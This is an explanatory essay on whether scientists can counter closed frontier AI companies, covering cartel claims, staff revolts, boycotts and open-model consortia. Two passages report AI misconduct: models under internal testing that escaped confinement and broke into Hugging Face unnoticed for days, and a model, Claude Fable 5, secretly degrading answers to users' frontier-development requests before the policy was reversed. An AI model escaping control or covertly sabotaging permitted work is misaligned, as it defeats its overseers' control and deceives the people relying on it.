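# Collective action by scientists as a counterweight to closed frontier AI companies

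## Frontier AI companies, researchers and the charge of a cartel

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached. At the end of 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest ones. They sell access to these models over the internet but do not release the models or most of what went into making them. Many researchers inside and outside the companies fear where this leads, and some have begun to ask whether scientists could act together as a counterweight. Some critics call the leading companies a cartel.

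Whether the word "cartel" is accurate affects what can be done. If the companies have agreed to keep others out, ending the agreement would let them in, and competition authorities have tools to do that. If each company excludes others for its own reasons, there is no agreement to end, and researchers who want open science must either change those reasons or build an alternative.

On 1 September 2026, closed models held the first four places in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and models that anyone may download held the next four, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Above all, the leading companies withhold the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. They usually also withhold the training data, the code and the details of their methods. Sometimes they withhold a whole model for a while. In August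 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model, which the public could not yet use, had produced advances on ten major open problems in mathematics, as Axios reported in *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

### From open papers to closed laboratories

Modern AI grew out of published work. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), an essay by four leaders of Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), traces this history back to the 1980s, when researchers openly shared back-propagation, the method by which a neural network corrects its weights after an error. University groups, notably Geoffrey Hinton's in Toronto, then showed what the method could do for speech and images. Public datasets such as ImageNet let researchers compare their results on the same data. Google and Facebook also gave away the programming libraries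 TensorFlow and PyTorch, and Mark Zuckerberg announced Facebook's new research laboratory, FAIR, in person at NeurIPS, the field's main conference.

By October 2025, when the essay appeared, much of this had reversed. Meta, formerly Facebook, had announced drastic cuts to FAIR. Google DeepMind no longer published the technical details of its leading models, held some papers back for six months and put them through stricter internal review. OpenAI and other corporate laboratories had come to prefer blog posts and product launches to peer-reviewed papers. The essay calls for money and computing power for universities, so its account is not disinterested, but it also concedes that the retreat is understandable, because models are expensive and the first company to market gains a great deal.

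Pei and Huang (2025), in *Open science falling behind in the era of artificial intelligence*, add another motive for keeping models closed, the worry that people will misuse released weights, though they think commercial interest weighs more. They also describe how openness benefited Meta. After it released the weights of its LLaMA models, it attracted researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and universities, and outsiders built more than 100,000 variants. Pei and Huang find it paradoxical that companies know of these benefits and still keep their models closed. This is less paradoxical for a leading company, which would mostly give away its lead by releasing its model, than for one that is behind and would gain allies.

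### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all. For example, a scientist can send questions to one of Anthropic's Claude Fable models and study the answers, but cannot examine its internals, and Anthropic can change or withdraw the model in the middle of a study.

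An open-weight model has trained weights that anyone may download and run, though its training data and code may stay private. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is an example. Anyone with enough hardware can run it, examine its internals and train it further, and Moonshot cannot withdraw it. But users cannot repeat the original training or check whether a test's questions were already in the training data.

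That requires a fully open model, one released with its weights, training data and code. A Swiss public consortium trained one, Apertus, on public supercomputers. Such models are rare. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for an account of the training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable "open" releases in August 2026 and found that none included one. Most of what people call open-source AI is therefore open-weight, and the strongest open-weight models trail the closed leaders by some months.

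### Three groups of researchers

"Scientists" is too broad for the people who might act together, because some build the closed models, some compete with the builders for students and ideas, and far more just use the models.

Employees have the most direct leverage over the companies. The journalist Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes top researchers as so scarce that the most elite command pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Employees told Curi that they had helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation to backing a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. It is hard to say how much of this was due to employees, since OpenAI credits what it observes in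 its own technology and executives were also responding to a public backlash. Employees' influence also has limits, and at the start of October 2026 OpenAI fired three of them for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Employees have conflicting interests, too. Those who succeed in slowing their company down may well end up poorer, because their pay vests over time and OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that may exceed a trillion dollars each.

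AI academics publish, review papers and train the people whom the companies hire, but they have far less computing power than the companies. Pei and Huang cite an annual count in which industry produced 55 notable models and universities none. They also cite figures showing that the share of new AI PhDs from American universities who went to industry rose from about 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, while the share who went to academia fell from about 42% to 20%. Academics have begun to organise around the problem. In June 2026 the Laude Institute, which the computer scientist Andy Konwinski runs, brought researchers, executives and academics to San Francisco for a working meeting about the concentration of talent, data and compute in a few closed laboratories. Heath (2026) reports in *The AI frontier is closing* that Konwinski told them the frontier closes "through a series of decisions" by people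 like those in the room.

Biologists, chemists, physicists and others who use AI models as instruments want a tool that is good, affordable and stable enough for a colleague to repeat the work. In a survey of 1,600 scientists that Pei and Huang discuss, respondents complained of too little computing power, money and access to good data, and 55% worried that AI would make fraud easier. Scientists matter little as customers to companies of this size. Their strongest asset is data. The Protein Data Bank holds more than 220,000 protein structures, and the Materials Project has calculations for over 154,000 inorganic compounds. But both collections are already public, so scientists could withhold only the data they have yet to produce.

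### What makes a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to restrict output, prices or access. When a few firms dominate a market without such an agreement, simply because entry costs too much for anyone else, economists call it an oligopoly. Firms in an oligopoly often behave alike. The owners of two petrol stations on one road may match each other's price rises, for example, but this is only parallel conduct unless they agree on the price. US law makes much the same distinction. An article in Lawfare on proposals for a pause in AI development explains that agreement is the key element in a case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against collusion. A company that decides on its own to pause has made no such agreement.

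A rough way to tell collusion from independent decisions is to ask whether a company would do the same thing if it expected its rivals not to. If it would, similar behaviour by several companies can be explained without a secret meeting.

Cooperation on safety is harder to classify, because it does involve agreements between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could lower the risk of catastrophe, but that fear of antitrust law may deter companies from cooperating. Whether such cooperation is anticompetitive depends on what the companies agree to do. Two companies can exchange a method for stopping a model from helping to make a biological weapon without taking anything from their customers, but if they agree to delay their next models, they reduce output, however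 good their motives. One respondent to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Accusations that the AI companies wanted a cartel grew in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading companies to slow down together and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that they could coordinate. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, replied in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* that this was "a cartel by any other name". Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026) reports similar criticism from Zack Kass, a former OpenAI sales executive, who spoke of "cartel-like policy", and Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade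 Commission, who said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded that the companies did not have to wait for an exemption to begin safety work.

Gomez competes with the companies under attack, though that does not make the argument wrong. The worry that incumbents will write the rules for everyone is serious, but "regulatory capture" describes it better than "cartel", because neither of the historical precedents Gomez cites involves rivals agreeing to produce less. In the credit-rating industry, the US securities regulator designated three firms in 1975, never published criteria for joining them, and still recognized only three in 2000. The result was an oligopoly protected by a barrier that the regulator had built. The European car industry won an antitrust exemption in 1985 that let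 manufacturers control who could sell and service their cars, so that case concerns manufacturers' power over their own dealers.

### The evidence for and against the label

The best evidence that the companies form a cartel is what they forbid and what they share. Their terms of service bar customers from using a model's answers to train a competing model, a technique called distillation. A university group that wanted to build a rival to Claude or ChatGPT could not lawfully train it on their answers. Each company gains from such a rule whatever the others do, so the rule by itself looks like parallel conduct.

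But companies now enforce it jointly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum's *Membership* page lists those four plus Amazon and Meta. Under the entry conditions in its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), a firm needs the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a record of attention to safety and a clear intention to contribute. No university could meet the condition about scale.

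In March 2025 all the member firms signed an agreement to exchange information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gave its subjects as threats, vulnerabilities and "capability advances". That last phrase might alarm a competition lawyer, since news of a rival's progress is commercially valuable. Later descriptions are narrower. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the firms exchange three kinds of material:

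- flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks", the tricks by which users get round a model's safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with models;
- "capabilities of concern", such as skill in cyberattack or in making biological weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared all of these, including collections of jailbreaks, under arrangements that ensure compliance with antitrust law. Outsiders cannot verify this because the exchange is confidential. The Forum plans to extend it to non-members, starting with other frontier companies, so academics who study the same flaws will have to wait.

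The companies' cooperation now extends beyond what could pass as safety work. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. The companies present this as a matter of national security, but they also have a financial interest, since US officials reportedly estimate that unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit. Of the established facts, this cooperation against cheaper competitors comes closest to supporting the charge of a cartel. It still falls short of one so long as each company decides for itself whom to cut off. An agreement to refuse the same customers would support the charge, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

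The companies compete openly in ways that count against the cartel label. Tech Brew notes that those cooperating on distillation normally poach one another's engineers. Meta reportedly offered some researchers $100 million or more to sign, whereas employers in a cartel would hold pay down. The companies also race to release models. Employees who petitioned in July 2026 for government help in slowing AI wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that the companies could ever restrain output as the oil exporters do, because Zuckerberg does not want to take part and technology executives are competitive by habit.

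Prices support the same conclusion less clearly. Mozilla calculates that the list price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. Much of that fall reflects better technology and the arrival of cheap open-weight models, so it is weak evidence of how hard the closed leaders compete with one another. It does show that buyers can go elsewhere, and they do. In August 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek ended Google's 51 weeks in first place for weekly requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models.

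The companies also disagree about open-weight models, which undercut their own on price. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that in July 2026 many technology firms signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban these models. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed, followed by Google and OpenAI, but Anthropic did not. Five of the Forum's six members therefore opposed a ban on their cheapest competition. Signing a letter takes little effort, but a cartel would be unlikely to oppose such a ban.

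On this evidence, the frontier companies form an oligopoly. They became secretive in parallel, but each had reasons that would hold even if the others had stayed open. The charge of a cartel is stronger against a joint slowdown, because no company would slow down alone and the agreement would restrict output. Some subscribers have already sued over an alleged agreement of that kind. This is discouraging for researchers who object to secrecy, because there is no pact to expose and each company would still benefit from secrecy after any slowdown ended.

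### The collective action problem

Companies that want to slow down would each lose too much by doing so alone, as Axios described in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Researchers who want to put pressure on the companies face a similar problem, which economists call a collective action problem. Everyone in a group would gain if enough of them acted, but each member does better by leaving the effort to others.

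Suppose that 100 researchers do paid testing for an AI company and want it to publish its safety results. Refusing the work costs a researcher $5,000 in fees. The company will give way if at least 60 refuse, and publication is worth $20,000 to each of the 100, including those who went on working. One of them, deciding what to do, faces these outcomes:

| Number of the other 99 who refuse | Result if this researcher refuses | Result if this researcher keeps working |
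|---|---|---|
| 40 | loses $5,000 | $0 |
| 59 | gains $15,000 | $0 |
| 75 | gains $15,000 | gains $20,000 |

Refusing is the better choice only in the middle row, where this one researcher's decision determines the outcome. On money alone, refusing is worthwhile only if the chance of being in that position is above one in four, the cost divided by the benefit. The real chance is much smaller, since even if each of the others is independently 60% likely to refuse, the probability that exactly 59 do so is about 8%. So the researcher keeps working, the other 99 reason the same way, and everyone ends with nothing, although each would have been $15,000 better off if all had refused.

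A conditional pledge that binds only once 60 people have signed removes the danger in the top row, because nobody gives up fees for a lost cause. The temptation in the bottom row to let others do the refusing remains. The table also leaves out conviction and loyalty to colleagues, which influence what people do. The July petition drew 1,224 signatures from AI workers. But OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it, as Semafor reported in *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026), so their employees risked little by signing, and their signatures are weak evidence of what they would do if the personal risk were greater.

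### Three strategies and a fourth view

Researchers who want a counterweight have three main ways to build one. They can withhold their labour, reviewing, data or business until the companies change course. They can publish what the companies keep secret and pool compute, data and staff to train their own models. Or they can press governments to do what researchers cannot, as the petitioners of July 2026 did. The collective action problem affects each differently. Withholding these things achieves nothing if too few researchers take part, whereas a single laboratory can produce a useful dataset. An appeal to government requires the least of its signatories, but they depend on the government to act.

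A fourth view is that nobody should build a counterweight, because frontier AI is safer when few companies control it. Its supporters point out that users can sometimes remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that published weights are almost impossible to take back. A government can also inspect a few companies more easily than it can police everyone with a copy. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, think it is more dangerous to let a few companies control access. Both camps found support in July 2026, when closed OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their confinement and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI did not know for several days that they had escaped. Safety advocates asked what would happen once downloadable models could do the same, while Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed an alliance to build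 open tools for defence.

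## The case for refusing to work with the companies

Refusal needs neither the money to build a rival model nor the consent of a government. Frontier AI companies depend on things that researchers supply, and researchers could agree to stop supplying them. The argument that this would move a company has four premises:

1. The companies need experts who are scarce.
2. Those experts can withdraw together.
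3. Their withdrawal would cost a company more than giving them what they ask for.
4. The company cannot find a substitute in time.

The argument is strongest for the most sought-after researchers. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best people. Scarcity also makes it easier to withdraw together, because a few specialists who know one another can agree on a demand more easily than thousands of strangers can. And because the companies are racing, an employer may pay almost anything to keep a team this month, even if it could replace that team within a year. If AI systems took over more of the research, the fourth premise would be weaker.

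The third premise can be put as an inequality. Let L be the group's leverage, meaning the loss that its withdrawal would impose after the company has replaced what it can. Let p be the probability, in the managers' eyes, that the group will really withdraw, and C the cost of conceding. Managers who care only about money will concede when

p × L > C

Suppose a team's departure would cost a company $400 million in delays, and its managers think there is a one in ten chance that the team will leave. The expected loss is $40 million, so they should grant any demand that costs less than that. The team can improve its position by making the threat more believable, recruiting colleagues who are harder to replace, or asking for less. Managers will also count the cost of any further demands that giving way might encourage.

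### What researchers can withhold

| What | Who can withhold it | What the company can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Staff, graduates and professors with job offers | Pay more, hire from rivals, automate |
| Peer review | Academics who referee for journals and conferences | Publish on its own website |
| Benchmark problems and expert training data | Specialists who write hard questions and grade models' answers | Pay other specialists, reuse public tests |
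| Endorsement | Independent evaluators, advisers, well-known scientists | Test in-house, find other advisers |
| Custom | Scientists and developers who pay to use the models | Rely on its other customers |

Refusing to peer review the companies' papers is probably the weakest of these options. The companies already prefer blog posts to refereed papers, so a refusal would mostly hurt the employees who still want to publish, and those employees are the most likely allies of open science.

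Withholding problems and training data is more promising, because few people can write a question in a field like algebraic geometry that a frontier model cannot answer. But companies pay specialists individually, and each one who accepts makes the others' refusal less effective. A boycott of benchmarks would also harm the public, which relies on outside tests to learn what the models can do.

Endorsement is harder to replace because it is valuable only if it comes from someone independent. Scientists' purchases make up little of the companies' revenue, but a visible boycott can hurt a company's reputation more than its sales. Some scientists already refuse on principle. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein explains such a refusal in *Would you invite a see-through Trojan horse into your home?* (2026). But a researcher who refuses alone gives up a tool that competitors still use.

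### Google and Project Maven

In April 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, opposing Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google was using AI to analyse footage from military drones. They wanted Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They also warned that Maven would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). About a dozen employees resigned, in what Gizmodo (2018) called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. More than 1,000 academics then signed their own petition.

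Google granted part of this. In June an executive reportedly told staff that the company would not seek to extend the contract, and days later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out technology whose use would cause or directly facilitate injury to people. But Castelino (2018) points out in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that Google planned to keep working on Maven until the contract expired the following year, and that it reserved the right to work with armed forces in other ways.

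The pledge on weapons lasted until February 2025, when Google took it off its website. In the spring of 2026, Google agreed that the US military could use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and one Google DeepMind researcher later put the number at around a thousand. This time Google did not change its position. Its managers told staff that the company "proudly" works with the military, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

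Current and former employees attributed the difference to layoffs, which had made people more cautious, and to automation, which had made them easier to do without. They also said that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its social network after Maven, so staff found it harder to organise and some had not heard of the new contract. Each of these changes weakens one of the four premises.

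The consequences of giving in to staff had also become more serious for Google. In 2018 the company gave up the renewal of one contract. By 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms from the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused them, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk and ordering the armed forces and all defence contractors to stop using its products. Google's managers could expect much the same treatment if they gave in.

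OpenAI's own Pentagon deal, earlier in 2026, led employees to object, at least one senior employee to resign and some customers to boycott ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI kept the contract but conceded more than Google did, perhaps because customers had objected as well as employees.

### The OpenAI staff revolt of 2023

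On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors who still opposed his return reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a director who had helped remove Altman three days earlier. Altman was back as chief executive by late Tuesday.

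All four premises held. Nearly the whole company had signed, and the board could not have hired another 747 people before the business collapsed. The threat was also credible. The signatories, quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*, wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported a post by the research scientist Noam Brown, who wrote that there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" unless Altman and Brockman returned.

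But the signatories were giving up little. Before the dismissal, employees had been about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital. Afterward, three former employees who had planned to take part told The Information that they expected the sale to fail or to fetch a lower price. The Information reported that once Altman was back, the sale was on again at a valuation of $86 billion, with investors ready to buy $1 billion of stock or more. Employees with shares to sell therefore had a financial reason to sign, apart from loyalty to Altman, and a job at Microsoft if the plan failed. Their position was very different from that of paid testers who each give up $5,000 for the common good.

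The staff used their power to restore an executive and to remove directors whose job was to hold the company to its charitable mission. The revolt shows that researchers can bring a frontier company to a halt within a few days, but it is poor evidence that they would do so for open science or at their own expense.

### Elite researchers and the three dismissals

Curi's account of October 2026 describes a quieter kind of influence, in which executives anticipate what their best researchers will tolerate. Its main examples are Brockman's abandoned $25 million donation and OpenAI's support for two state bills. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to settle its dispute with the Pentagon. When Jacob Coxon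 resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his criticism.

On 1 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Some of the conduct involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had all recently posted about the dangers of AI. Three weeks before the announcement, Korbak had written of being "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy" to be allowed to say so.

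Korbak, Wang and Balesni believe that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety, but the company disputes this (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, they say that they followed the working norms of the time and that their former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or to work with outside experts as they used to.

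Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without seeing the investigation's findings. Even if OpenAI is entirely right about the facts, the dismissal of three employees may discourage their former colleagues from signing a collective demand that the company opposes, whatever protection the law may give them. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed the July petition, by contrast, had the company's backing.

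### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Outside researchers won their clearest concession in June 2026, mostly by complaining. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. One paragraph disclosed a new kind of restriction. When a user asked for help developing frontier models, Anthropic would make the answer worse without telling the user. Its examples of such work were pretraining pipelines, systems that spread training over many machines, and AI chip design. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the paragraph at length.

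Anthropic listed three methods for weakening an answer:

- changing the prompt that the model receives;
- adding a "steering vector", a pattern of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction;
- applying a small amount of extra training that alters the model's behaviour without retraining all of it.

Requests about hacking, biology and chemistry also triggered safeguards, but in those cases the user saw a notice and got an answer from a weaker model.

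Anthropic's reason was that recent models can speed up their own development. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it did not want to help the people most willing to break that rule. It estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

For a scientist, a secretly weakened answer is worse than a refusal. Suppose a university group uses Fable 5 to write code for a new training method, and the method performs badly. The group cannot tell whether the idea was wrong or Anthropic weakened the code, so it may abandon a method that works, or even publish a paper saying that it doesn't.

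*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) recounts that critics found the paragraph within hours. Nathan Lambert, who had led work on open models at the research institute AI2, called the company "anti-science". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to develop an AI scientist, thought that concentrating these abilities would slow research on diseases such as cancer. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that talk of safety had been a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while hampering anyone else who tried. Some safety experts who usually side with Anthropic joined the criticism.

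Anthropic backed down the next day, apologising and admitting that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reproduces the longer explanation Anthropic gave later. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it would have needed time to make one robust. It could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, which let it release the model sooner and with few false alarms. From that week, Anthropic would openly send flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tell developers whose software calls Claude directly why a request was refused.

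Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* noted that Anthropic would still not let outsiders use Fable 5 for work it classed as frontier development. Willison would have preferred the company to drop the whole category. Making the restriction visible helps scientists, who can use another model if they know that Claude's help is limited. But it doesn't address Howard's objection, because Anthropic's own researchers kept an advantage that outsiders could not buy.

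It is unclear whether this was collective refusal, since the critics had no pledge and no common demand. They could mainly withhold their goodwill and their business. These mattered more than usual that week because Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days before, and it has long presented itself as the company that researchers can trust.

### Academics who turn the companies down

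In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas describe how friends and colleagues have left universities for what they call the "Silicon Tower". They worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build, so their case for refusal does not depend on hurting the companies. A professor who stays can train students and advise a legislature without having a financial stake in the result.

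Refusing largely avoids the collective action problem, because one refusal does some good even if nobody else follows. It also answers the argument that someone else will do the work anyway. Someone else may well take the company job, but the university keeps a professor it would otherwise have lost.

The difficulty with refusal is that expertise goes out of date. Chandar and Frazier themselves point out that company researchers use models months ahead of anything the public has, and that for each day the median OpenAI researcher works, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work. An academic who has never used these systems may be independent but not know enough to regulate them. Governments therefore have good reason to demand access for outsiders, and refusal alone looks incomplete.

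Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, goes further and asks people who already work at the companies to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that their safety work is not slowing the race enough. He also quotes Coxon on the "atmosphere of almost resignation" at Anthropic, where people accept that the race will happen and try to make their own part of it safe. If many of them are waiting for others to act first, they face the collective action problem again, and a public call to leave might help solve it.

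Scientists who refuse to work with the companies can go to LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build safer AI. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October 2026. That is a large sum for a research institute, but the companies have offered individual researchers packages of a similar size.

The people most likely to answer such a call have little leverage. Researchers who worry most about safety tend to work on safety, and a company can probably release its next model without them. If they leave and the engineers who train the models stay, the company loses its internal critics but barely slows down. Bengio's appeal would put real pressure on a company only if it also persuaded those engineers.

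### What the concessions cost

Most of the demands that succeeded required the companies to give up little. Google let one contract lapse and kept its freedom to work with the military. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman left OpenAI's board in 2023, but the company lost nothing by taking him back. Brockman kept $25 million. Anthropic took on some engineering work and more false alarms, and went on refusing the same kind of request. OpenAI may have conceded more by supporting state regulation, since audits cost money and can delay a release, but the researchers' share of the credit is least clear in that case. Google's staff asked for a larger concession in 2026 and did not get it.

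The inequality predicts this, so it does not refute the case for refusal. But it means nobody has yet tested the method on the demands that matter most to open science, such as releasing the weights of a leading model. Suppose releasing them would cost a company $10 billion. If its managers thought a walkout only 10% likely, they would give in only if it would cost them more than $100 billion. If they were almost sure of it, as OpenAI's board had reason to be in 2023, a loss of just over $10 billion would be enough. Researchers who want something expensive may therefore gain more from a credible job offer elsewhere, like the one Microsoft made, than from another thousand signatures.

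## The case for publishing openly and pooling resources

An open laboratory at the frontier could offer discontented company researchers another job and publish its work without any company's consent. Andy Konwinski, who runs the Laude Institute, wants many institutions to build one together. He co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, and is spending $100 million of his own money through Laude, according to *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026). He calls the alternative "feudalism with better branding," in which two or three companies own the basic resource and everyone else rents it.

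### Concentration as a risk

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay he published the day after Laude's Open Frontier meeting of 30 June 2026, Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. He objects to the usual remedy of limiting access, arguing that its supporters treat concentration of power as a protection when it is itself a danger. He compares AI to electricity, oil and the railways, because whoever controls such a resource also controls who can do research with it and who can build a business on it.

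Konwinski's main example is Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5. Most critics objected that Anthropic had weakened answers in secret. Konwinski objects that its managers "assumed the decision was theirs to make". His objection is more fundamental because it would still apply if Anthropic made the limits visible, and even if the managers meant well and had decided correctly.

Konwinski also denies that secrecy makes AI safer. "Safety is error correction", he writes, arguing that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because capable people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Aviation only partly supports this, because investigators publish what they learn from crashes so that every airline can act on it, but manufacturers do not publish complete engine designs. The comparison is a better argument for publishing failures and test results than for publishing weights.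 Konwinski's position allows for that distinction, since he does not want "openness at all costs". A research commons could let scientists at a hundred universities study a dangerous model without letting everyone download it.

Konwinski's last argument is about careers. Heath reports that the large companies paid two to three times as much as universities a decade ago, and more than ten times as much by 2026. The companies also have most of the computing power. Researchers who stay outside are independent but risk working on problems that the companies have already solved. Konwinski wants a commons where researchers could work at the frontier and still publish.

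Konwinski takes hope from the internet. Telephone and computer companies had good reason to build closed networks, but Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that let any network talk to any other, and Tim Berners-Lee designed a web on which anyone could build. The precedent shows that a few people's decisions can keep a technology open. It is less helpful on funding, because anyone could adopt a published protocol at little cost, whereas Konwinski himself puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars.

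He concedes that even a well-funded commons will not match the budgets of the largest companies, so he proposes that it avoid competing with them directly. Scarcity may push researchers towards new designs and alignment methods that the companies have overlooked, and an open community could write the benchmarks that companies train their models to pass. One team with a Laude grant built a benchmark that Amodei mentioned when Anthropic launched Claude 4. Building benchmarks is an inexpensive way to influence what the companies work on, but it doesn't change who owns the result.

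The people at Open Frontier resolved to build the commons. Heath, who was there, summed up the contest as "China and closed labs are winning".

### What scientists need beyond the weights

Chinese companies have released the strongest open-weight models, which already give scientists much that closed models do not. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* recommends that researchers consider open-weight models because someone else can retrieve and run the same model later. Repeating an analysis exactly also requires the same settings and software, and perhaps the same hardware. The paper does not advise against closed models, which often perform better.

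The linguist Styler takes the stricter view that an experimenter who does not control the model is doing "vibe science" rather than a controlled experiment. Some questions require more than control of the weights. Suppose a model gives worse medical advice in Portuguese than in English. A researcher with the weights can measure the difference and perhaps find where in the network it arises. To learn whether a shortage of Portuguese medical texts caused it, the researcher also needs the training data, and to test that explanation, the means to retrain a model with more of those texts.

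James Landay, who directs Stanford's HAI, calls releasing only a model's weights "open distribution". In the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he asks for the code, the tools and the training data as well, or at least an account of the data that outsiders can audit. He warns that if "open" only means downloadable, the world will have exchanged one set of closed laboratories for another, and power will be just as concentrated.

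### Lambert's consortium

Nathan Lambert, the former Ai2 researcher who criticised the Fable limits, thinks that only a consortium can fund open models near the frontier over the long term. In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, he argues that the cost of training a competitive model is rising from millions of dollars to billions. A company that spends so much can earn more by selling access to its best model than by giving it away, so fewer companies will release their best models openly. Meanwhile, more businesses are coming to depend on open models. Few of them could afford a whole training run, but each could afford a share. Lambert suggests that many would pay a tenth of the cost or, if the consortium grew large enough, a fiftieth.

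If a model costs $2 billion, ten members would pay $200 million each and fifty would pay $40 million each. But the weights will be public, so a company that pays nothing will get the same model. Lambert proposes giving members extra benefits, such as a say in the sizes of the models or early access to build tools for them. If these benefits are worth $50 million to a bank, it should join the consortium of fifty even if it is sure that the model will be trained without its money. It should refuse to join the consortium of ten unless it thinks its $200 million will decide whether anyone trains the model. A conditional pledge would help, because no company would have to pay until enough others had signed.

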